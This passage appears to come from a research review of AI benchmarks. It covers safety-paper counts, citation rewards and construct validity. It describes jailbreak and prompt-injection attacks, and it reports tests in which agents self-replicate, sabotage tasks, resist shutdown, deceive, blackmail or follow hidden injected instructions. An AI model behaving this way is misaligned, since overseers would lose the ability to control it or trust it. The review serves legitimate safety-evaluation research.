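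The best example is AlexNet. Before 2012, most machine learning researchers thought deep neural networks were impractical and lacked a good theory. AlexNet then achieved a much lower error rate than its rivals on ImageNet, a test that the whole field understood. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks, the field might have accepted deep learning many years later, or never. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise".

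In this case, a shared benchmark helped an unpopular method, because peer reviewers who doubted neural networks could dismiss a record score less easily than an argument. Researchers can therefore converge on a benchmark without converging on a method, at least at first.

But the two did go together later. Koch and Peterson conclude that the focus on accuracy left AI with a "monoculture", in which researchers build ever larger deep learning models at the expense of other approaches. In their account, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several older methods faded after about 2014, partly because benchmarks suited deep learning, whose scores could be raised with more data and computing power. When only record scores lead to prestigious publications, the safest choice is to improve a proven method in small steps. Koch and Peterson also link the monoculture to high energy use,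 privacy violations and models that are hard to explain, none of which lowers an accuracy score.

*Position* (2026) also questions how much benchmark scores prove, citing evidence that the choice of test set can decide which model looks best and that differences between repeated runs of the same method can be larger than the reported gains. It argues that researchers should judge work by its ideas and design experiments to test them. That might encourage more variety, but it would bring back the problem benchmarks were meant to solve, which is that experts often disagree about which ideas are good.

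Historical evidence can't establish how much of AI's progress came from benchmarks, because computers became much faster and data more plentiful over the same years. Koch and Peterson credit both with the success of deep learning. There is also no comparable field without benchmarks to compare AI with. The case for convergence is therefore plausible but unproven, and it also applies to safety evaluation. If every developer ran the same few safety tests, outsiders could compare their systems, but hazards that those tests left out would be easier to miss.

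### Safety evaluation in these records

None of these records measures safety evaluation. Lu and colleagues put safety and capability research in the same category. Koch and colleagues and Ott and colleagues divided benchmarks by task or field, not by whether they test for harm. Xue and colleagues attribute the growth in benchmark papers partly to interest in fairness, ethics and robustness, but they do not report how many of the benchmarks test for these. They also found that the number of papers on safety and robustness was growing faster than the number on other topics. This would be unexpected if other research were simply displacing safety work, but these papers include much besides evaluation.

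The records do not show that AI's growth came at the expense of safety evaluation. The subfields whose share of computer science shrank were systems and theory. Systems includes computer security, some of which is relevant to AI safety, but computer science grew so quickly that the number of systems papers could have risen even as their share fell.

The records do show one way that concentration on capability benchmarks can hide harm. Koch and colleagues found that face recognition research relied on a small number of datasets, many with serious racial and gender biases. A system can score well on such a dataset and still fail often on faces from groups that rarely appear in it. Police forces have used face recognition, so these failures can have serious consequences. In this case, a more varied set of capability benchmarks would also have been a better safety evaluation.

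A search for hazards that no benchmark covers could follow the method of an earlier study of AI benchmarks in medicine, which Ott and colleagues describe. That study compared the available benchmarks with the tasks clinicians most wanted AI to help with. Some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work, had no benchmarks.

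## Counts and citations of safety evaluation research

Several projects have counted AI safety papers, and their estimates range from about 3% of all AI research to about 20% of research on large language models. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the higher figure, based on nearly 50,000 safety papers among more than 250,000 on language models in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

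The lower figure is based on the latest data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at a US organization, 21% of the world total, so that total must be about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles.

### Why the counts differ

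ETO's estimate compares safety research with all AI research, including image recognition and robotics, while Chu and colleagues' estimate compares it only with papers on language models. The two estimates also use different databases. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports just over 130,000 articles on language models for 2019 to 2024, about half as many as Chu and colleagues report for a much shorter period.

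Counts also depend on what qualifies as safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines it as work on making AI systems do their job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes research on explaining a model's decisions, reducing bias and coping with unusual inputs, but not most work on privacy. A paper must be mainly about safety to count.

Keyword searches are less strict. Chu and colleagues searched a database for papers on hallucination (a model presenting false information as fact) and got about 37,100 results, most of which mentioned hallucination only as background. If the total of 50,000 safety papers comes from similar searches, it includes many papers that are not about safety.

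Two other projects counted papers from narrower sets of sources. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers generative AI papers from five leading companies and six US universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers three machine learning conferences.

| Source | Papers included | Period | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
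| Chu and colleagues | Language models | Two years from November 2022 | Nearly 50,000 | 20% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI, 11 institutions | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | 4% |
| ETO | All AI research in English | 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 | 3% |

Safety's share of AI research has been rising, whatever its exact size. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries for which ETO lists both growth rates. From 2019 to 2024, US safety research grew by 66% and US AI research by 35%. In China, safety research grew by 365% and AI research by 119%.

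None of these totals counts safety evaluation separately, but safety papers in the conference data are sorted by subject, which allows a rough estimate. There are 286 papers on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 55 on dangerous capabilities. Together they make up about 15% of safety papers and 0.6% of all papers at these conferences. The estimate is probably too low, because the project did not count research on hallucination and fairness as safety research, and some papers on other safety subjects also include tests.

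Much of the growth at these conferences has come from outside the organizations that specialize in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organization or funder on the project's list of specialists. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text were. The list is incomplete, but the change suggests that many researchers with no special commitment to safety now choose to work on it. They would be less likely to choose it if safety research were bad for their careers.

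### Citations for safety papers

Safety articles receive more citations than other AI articles on average, although the gap may be shrinking. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives an average of 33 citations for safety articles, compared with the 28 that ETO reported a year later. The average for all AI articles was 16 both times. The latest data give averages by country:

| Country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
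|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Safety articles also lead in the other four countries that appear in both lists. Safety research has grown faster, so its articles are probably newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. Comparing articles of the same age might therefore show a larger gap.

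However, part of the citation advantage may come from who writes the articles. In China, the average safety article has 59% more citations than the average AI article, but at Tsinghua University, a leading Chinese university, the difference is only 8%. At Microsoft, safety articles average slightly fewer citations than AI articles in general, and at Meta they average 70.5 compared with 112.2. Some researchers at prominent institutions might therefore gain few citations, or lose some, by moving into safety.

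The averages also don't represent a typical paper well. In the United States, 1,643 articles are among the most-cited 10% of safety articles worldwide. They make up 14% of US safety articles but receive about 68% of the citations.

Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers from five companies averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for papers from six universities. After adjusting for topic, company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities, mostly for work on testing models and on training them to follow people's intentions. Evaluation research can therefore attract many citations, though perhaps partly because readers care about these companies' models.

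These figures give no sign that citations penalize safety research, but evaluation is only a small part of what ETO counts.

### Safety benchmarks and other safety papers

Chu and colleagues studied the rewards for one kind of safety evaluation more closely. They compared 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three topics: hallucination, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules), and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). The other papers came from four public reading lists on AI safety, which also included all 31 benchmarks.

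Chu and colleagues' main measure was citation density, the number of citations per day since a paper's release, excluding self-citations. Benchmark papers averaged 0.095 citations a day and the other papers 0.114, or about 35 and 42 a year. Since a few very popular papers can raise an average, they also compared benchmark papers with other papers in pairs. The benchmark paper had the higher density more often than the lower, by 11 percentage points. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time.

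Chu and colleagues conclude that any real difference is small, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 31-point lead for benchmark papers to a 9-point lead for the others. The study is therefore good evidence against a large citation penalty for building a safety benchmark, though it can't rule out a moderate advantage.

Benchmarks did better on GitHub, where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like. The analysis covered the 27 benchmark papers and 168 other papers with public code. When a benchmark was paired with another project, the benchmark had more stars more often than fewer, by 35 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the other projects averaged about 55 more stars, because a few of them were extremely popular. Building a benchmark may therefore be a more reliable way to get some attention, while other safety work offers a better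 chance of becoming very popular.

The results also varied by topic. Prompt injection benchmarks averaged 0.075 citations a day, compared with 0.046 for other papers on the subject. Jailbreak benchmarks were also cited more than other jailbreak papers, but hallucination benchmarks were cited less than other hallucination papers. Each topic had between 6 and 13 benchmarks, so one highly cited paper could change any of these averages.

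The study's main limitation on the question of neglect is that its control group consists of other safety research. If every safety paper received half as many citations as an equally good capability paper, the study would find the same result. It therefore can't show whether safety benchmarks get fewer citations than mathematics benchmarks. A better test would match safety and capability benchmarks released in the same month by authors with similar records.

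### Famous authors and working code

Citation density was closely linked to the prominence of a benchmark's authors. Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the highest h-index, which summarizes a researcher's citation record, among each paper's authors. Its rank correlation with citation density was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the 31 papers in the same order and 0 would mean that they had no tendency to rise together.

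This may be a Matthew effect, or prominent researchers may build better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. It is less likely that successful benchmarks made their authors prominent, since one paper can raise an h-index by at most 1.

Chu and colleagues also checked the quality of the code. They used programs to score it for errors and ease of maintenance, and two researchers spent more than 220 hours trying to run it. The researchers got the code working within four hours for about 68% of the benchmark papers, but it worked without changes for only 39%.

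Papers with working code had significantly higher citation density than papers without accessible code. Citations were not significantly linked to coding standards or maintenance. The study covered only 31 benchmarks, so it could have missed a weak link. In a survey of 42 safety researchers, 20 said better code made them more willing to cite a paper, while 14 said it made no difference.

Poorly maintained benchmarks can make safety results hard to compare. When an update to a widely used software library broke some of the benchmarks, the two testers repaired them in different ways. Two research teams could also make different repairs and get different scores for the same model. If researchers don't earn citations for maintaining benchmarks, a field can have plenty of safety benchmarks but few that still work reliably.

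### Risks from AI agents

A large number of benchmarks may still leave important harms untested. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, looked for such gaps in tests of AI agents. They found two benchmarks from 2023 and a total of 40 by early 2026. They then recorded which risks each benchmark mainly set out to test:

| Risk | Benchmarks |
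|---|---|
| Harm from interactions between agents | 9 |
| Corrupted or manipulated memory | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Exposure of private data | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Harmful mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Carrying out harmful requests | 4 |
| Breaking rules to reach a goal | 4 |
| Physical and other environmental hazards | 3 |
| Unreliable behavior, such as acting on a hallucination | 0 |

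Some benchmarks cover two risks, so the numbers add up to more than 40. Loss of control has six benchmarks, more than prompt injection, which does not fit the idea that researchers ignore loss of control. All six were published in 2025 or 2026, and they include tests of whether agents can copy themselves to other computers, secretly sabotage a task or resist being shut down.

Unreliable behavior has no dedicated benchmark, although seven benchmarks touch on it. This gap exists even though many papers discuss hallucination in chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, an agent that hallucinates may send money to the wrong account or delete the wrong file.

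Even well-covered risks have gaps. Seven benchmarks test an agent's memory, mostly by having an attacker tamper with it, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarizes a long conversation to save space. According to Li and colleagues, losing these instructions has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use.

Most of the 40 benchmarks are also simplified. Thirty-four put the agent in an artificial setting, and only five use realistic software environments or live websites. Li and colleagues found that more realistic benchmarks tend to report more unsafe behavior, so a simple test may make an agent look safer than it is. Twenty-four of the benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent could get a perfect score on them by refusing to do anything.

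Results for one risk may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks that covered three kinds of risk and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Even many more tests of harmful requests would therefore be a poor substitute for testing a neglected hazard.

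These counts depend on judgment. One of the researchers assigned risks to the benchmarks and AI models then checked for mistakes, but no second person classified the benchmarks independently. The review also leaves out tests of chatbots that can't take actions, so it misses much of the research on jailbreaks and hallucination.

### Known and unknown risks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, including many for chatbots. They sorted them by how well researchers already understood the risk:

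- 170 test for known problems with prepared questions, such as whether a model gives biased answers about certain groups.
- 33 search for new forms of a known problem, for example by generating new attacks automatically.
- 5 apply findings from other research that safety tests usually overlook, such as the tendency of models to do worse on unfamiliar data.
- 2 look for problems that nobody had anticipated.

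This imbalance arises partly because benchmarks use fixed tasks, which suit problems that researchers can describe in advance. Open-ended methods, such as competitions to attack a model, are better at finding unexpected problems, but a review of benchmarks would exclude most of these methods. The review is therefore stronger evidence of the limits of benchmarks than of neglect across all safety evaluation.

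Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, though some limits would be easy to state. A reader who sees a good score on one of the others may assume that the benchmark covers more than it does.

Yu and colleagues also suggest accounting for how often a risk arises. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of conversations. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. By this method, it would comply with a self-harm request about once in 91,000 conversations and with a request for sexual content about once in 110.

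Such figures could help researchers decide which tests matter most, but severity matters as well as frequency. One dangerous answer about self-harm may do more damage than many answers with sexual content. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

### Benchmarks and European rules

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked benchmarks against the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists abilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. They used a language model to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with this list, after checking its judgment on a sample of 597 human-labeled questions.

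On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could escape human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The apparent crowding around hallucination depends heavily on which benchmarks the study included. There were only six, and nearly 60% of the questions came from MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Another 30% came from BBQ, a test of social bias. Only 790 questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to tempt models into making false statements. A general knowledge test can reveal that a model gives wrong answers, but it is not expected to show whether the model can copy itself.

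The study is good evidence that a developer can't meet the European rules with popular general benchmarks alone, but much weaker evidence about which risks safety researchers choose to study. RepliBench, one of the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues describe, came out in the same year and has 86 tasks related to self-replication.

### Jailbreaks, hallucination and loss of control

The conference data give some support to the idea that crowding occurs within safety research. From 2019 to 2026, they include 584 papers on red-teaming (which includes much of the work on jailbreaks) and robustness to deliberately misleading inputs. That is about six times the 98 papers on tests of dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, and methods for controlling untrusted models.

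The ratio exaggerates the difference, because another 164 papers on how people can supervise very capable AI systems also bear on loss of control. Part of the difference is also historical, since misleading inputs were already the largest subject of safety research at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, when few AI systems could act on their own. Six benchmarks for loss of control appeared in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that researchers respond when a new hazard becomes easier to study.

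Jailbreaks are also easier to study. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test jailbreaks and score them by the share of attempts that succeed. To test whether an agent would evade human control, researchers have to build a situation in which it could try, then work out what it was doing. Researchers may therefore prefer jailbreaks for convenience (the streetlight effect), even if citations play no part.

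To show citation herding, a study would have to find that papers on jailbreaks earn more citations than equally good papers on loss of control, and that researchers choose jailbreaks for that reason. Chu and colleagues can't make this comparison because they studied only jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection. Their control group contains 246 papers on jailbreaks and 103 on hallucination, but it would contain none on loss of control even if many existed.

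The evidence that hallucination research is crowded is even weaker. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as hallucinations, coding errors and factual errors. After dividing credit among authors' institutions, they counted about 52 papers, or 1% of the generative AI research from the 11 institutions. Their search terms may have missed some papers, but the count is far below the 37,100 that Chu and colleagues found in a keyword search of the wider literature.

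Strauss and colleagues see a different imbalance, in which companies pay too much attention to speculative dangers from the model itself and too little to harm in everyday use. They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with the high-risk subjects they searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None dealt with users becoming addicted to a chatbot or forming a relationship with it. They suggest that commercial interests and concern about human extinction both contributed to this pattern.

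The same body of research can seem to neglect loss of control or to neglect everyday harm, depending on which one the reader considers more important. The counts can't settle that disagreement. Both subjects could also have too little research while a third has more than it needs.

Separate evidence indicates that tests for loss of control remain weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of properties that could leave developers unable to predict or steer a system. Seven assessments covered strategic deception, but only two studies covered self-replication, and their results conflicted. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

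Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence and covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so the number of studies they included is weak evidence of how many exist. Their judgments of quality are more informative. They found that none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior outside the test.

A lack of tests could make models less safe. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents over several turns of conversation, found them especially vulnerable in loss-of-control scenarios. It suggests this may be because developers rarely expose models to such tests, so agents don't recognize that a routine change to a procedure may weaken human oversight. The scenarios may also simply be harder, because the changes look like ordinary office work.

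More researchers and more citations would not solve every problem with these tests. Uuk and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous abilities both responsibly and fully realistically. For example, finding out for certain whether a model can copy itself across the internet and avoid being shut down would require letting it try.

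## Statistical tests of what safety benchmarks measure

A count of safety benchmarks shows how much work researchers have labeled as safety evaluation, but not what the benchmarks measure. If scores on a popular safety benchmark rise whenever models get better at reading and reasoning, more papers that use it may reveal little about safety. The field could then appear to have plenty of safety tests while leaving important harms unmeasured.

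Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) adapts two checks for it from the social sciences. A test's results should agree with those of other tests of the same thing (convergent validity), and agree less with those of tests of different things (discriminant validity). For example, a test of racial bias should rank AI models in much the same order as other bias tests, and should not simply reproduce the order from a reasoning test.

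### Comparing two rankings

Researchers often measure this agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order). Suppose that two tests rank five systems as follows:

| System | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on capability test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on safety test | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, the rank correlation is:

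1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four of the systems differ by one rank and C does not differ, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which suggests that the safety test mostly measures capability.

But five systems are too few to be sure. Two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 about one time in 15. The result can also depend on a single system. If A came last on the safety test and C, D and E each moved up one place, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to −0.1.

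### A single score for capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply this kind of test to a wide range of safety benchmarks. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so this combination, their capability score, captured 70.8% of the variation in all 12.

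Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models seemed safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
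| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
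| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The capability score explains 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks used to compute it, so a typical one of them should have a correlation of about 0.84 (√0.708) with the score. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close to that, although their names suggest they measure something else.

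More capable models were better at recognizing moral norms in ETHICS but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a model's knowledge of right and wrong evidently differs from its behavior. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without checking the data, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures often turned out to be wrong.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate closely with capability, a developer can raise them by training a larger model and report the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and it need not be deliberate. They suggest that work by well-known safety researchers gets labeled as safety research by default, that companies want to look responsible, and that grant applicants describe capability research as safety research to appeal to funders. If so, more funding for safety could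 produce more papers labeled as safety research without much more measurement of harm.

The choice of formula can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as answers become more reliable. For a model that always reports the same confidence and is right a share p of the time, the second term is p × (1 − p). If such a model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is equally well calibrated, but it gets a much better Brier score of about 0.05.

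This effect was large in real models. The Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure based only on calibration error correlated at 0.20. A researcher could measure calibration separately from capability just by changing the formula.

How many of the benchmarks correlate with capability, around half in this case, depends on which ones Ren and colleagues included. One was GPQA, a science exam that its creators intended for experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, and many people would not call it a safety benchmark. The 26 models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which makes a correlation with capability easier to see than it would be among leading models of similar ability. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

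### What later studies found

Later research supports the use of a single capability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Safety seems less unified. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three factors to explain 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

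Some of the eight benchmarks largely duplicated each other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and models' results on the two correlated at 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model could therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. Counting benchmarks also overstates how much information they provide when many of them measure the same tendency to refuse.

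Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and excluded eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks generally agreed with one another, even when they were meant to measure different abilities. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often disagreed, particularly those on bias and refusal. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly linked to capability benchmarks than to others on their own subject, though for privacy and unsafe behavior the link to capability was negative.

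Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of bias, may partly reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. A developer that reported only BBQ accuracy could improve it without making its model less biased.

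In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Benchmarks that used another AI model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to test different things.

Weak agreement doesn't prove the safety benchmarks are poor. Desai and colleagues point out that a subject such as bias may include several different problems, which good tests would measure separately. But a reader can't assume that a model that scores well on one bias test would do well on another.

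Correlations can also mislead when researchers pool results from different settings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages. Across all 100 combinations, models with higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU had fewer successful attacks against them (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after adjusting for each model's average and each language's average. A model that was unusually good at a particular language was therefore no harder to attack in it, contrary to what a reader might infer from the pooled correlation.

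Researchers can design safety tests whose scores do not simply rise with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model the same question first under pressure to answer falsely, then several times without pressure. If the answer under pressure contradicts the model's usual answer, the benchmark counts it as a lie. A model that is consistently mistaken loses points for accuracy but not for honesty. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

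*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety scores and a chatbot ranking based on users' votes. It treated that ranking as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined it, under its earlier name, as a measure of alignment with human preferences.

### An audit of agent benchmarks

Most of these studies tested chatbots, but Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. They asked whether someone choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's, and how closely the safety scores followed scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

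In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. The audit used 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 harmless. Researchers can summarize the answers in several ways. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model correctly calls unsafe.

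Among 20 models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with specificity. The definitions of the two metrics explain much of the difference. To get a high balanced accuracy, a model has to catch unsafe records without raising many false alarms, which requires it to understand what the agent did. Specificity measures only how well it avoids false alarms, so a model that called every record harmless would have a specificity of 100% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Specificity therefore depends partly on how readily a model raises an alarm, which may have little to do with its knowledge.

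So R-Judge can look like a capability test or like something almost unrelated to capability, depending on how the same answers are scored. Specificity's weak correlation with capability does not make it the better measure of safety, since a model that misses every danger can score perfectly on it.

R-Judge's official score, called F1, has the opposite weakness. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that called every record unsafe would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its alarms would be correct. Its F1 score would be:

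2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though the program would not have to read the records. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues also compared specificity on R-Judge (how well a model recognizes harmless behavior) with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among the first seven, it had been −0.64, which suggested that models that were better at recognizing harmless behavior were also more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

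Chance can easily produce a result like the first one. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of their rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A researcher who tested only one of those groups could have reported a strong relationship that the full set of models does not support.

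The correlation between specificity and MMLU shrank in the same way, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. With only the first nine, specificity would have appeared to mostly measure capability.

Even a sample of 18 models is too small to rule out a trade-off. When Wang and colleagues left out one company's models at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same company often share data and training methods, so these 18 provide less evidence than 18 unrelated models would. Li and colleagues found no agreement among four agent benchmarks, but they tested only 12 models, so the same caution applies. Still, some of the differences they found were too large to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, yet it followed the hidden instructions in nearly every test on another benchmark, AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the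 least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

Wang and colleagues found one strong link between safety tests. After they adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks among 19 models. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that AgentHarm measures that behavior, but not that it measures safety in general.

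A weak agent can also look safe because it fails at the harmful task. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models. Li and colleagues cite a similar problem in tests of web agents, which the researchers who found it called "security by incompetence". In such tests, a more capable model could get a worse safety score even if it were no more willing to do harm.

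### When the danger grows with capability

A benchmark can track capability and still be a good safety test if the danger grows with capability. WMDP, for example, tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. More capable models know more of it, and a test that failed to detect this would be useless. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design in ways GPT-2 can't.

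Ren and colleagues accept this. They consider WMDP unlikely to lead to safetywashing because its safety score falls as models improve, so a developer can't raise the score just by training a larger model. The developer can raise it by removing the dangerous knowledge, which the test is meant to encourage. They are concerned about benchmarks on which general progress looks like progress in safety.

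One defense of those benchmarks is that if more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues reply that such problems are likely to shrink anyway as developers build larger models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, advises readers to focus on "safety problems that aren't solved with scale".

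This argument is good for deciding which problems to research, but weaker for deciding which tests developers should run. A correlation with capability shows how a benchmark ranks models, not how safe each one is. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, give dangerous medical advice in 30%, 20% and 10% of cases. The correlation would be perfect, but a hospital would still need to know that the best model gives dangerous advice in 10% of cases. The problem may also shrink too slowly to protect people who use the models in the meantime.

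A model's capability is a poor substitute for testing its safety, because equally capable models can behave very differently. In a larger sample collected by Wang and colleagues, the more capable models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios anywhere from 1% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

### Effort spent on what is easy to score

These results suggest that safety evaluation can be neglected even where there are many safety benchmarks. For example, a count might show 40 safety benchmarks in a field, but if 15 mostly track general ability and another 15 measure how strictly models refuse requests, only ten are left for everything else.

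Much of the existing effort seems to go into what is easy to score. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, and most use prepared prompts that the reviewers describe as "optimized for ease of measurement". Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 28 score behavior with fixed rules, and only three are meant to measure an agent's dispositions, such as a tendency to scheme. Fixed rules are often more reliable than an AI judge, so they can be a sensible choice for any one benchmark. But a gap arises when few researchers study the harms that such rules can't capture.

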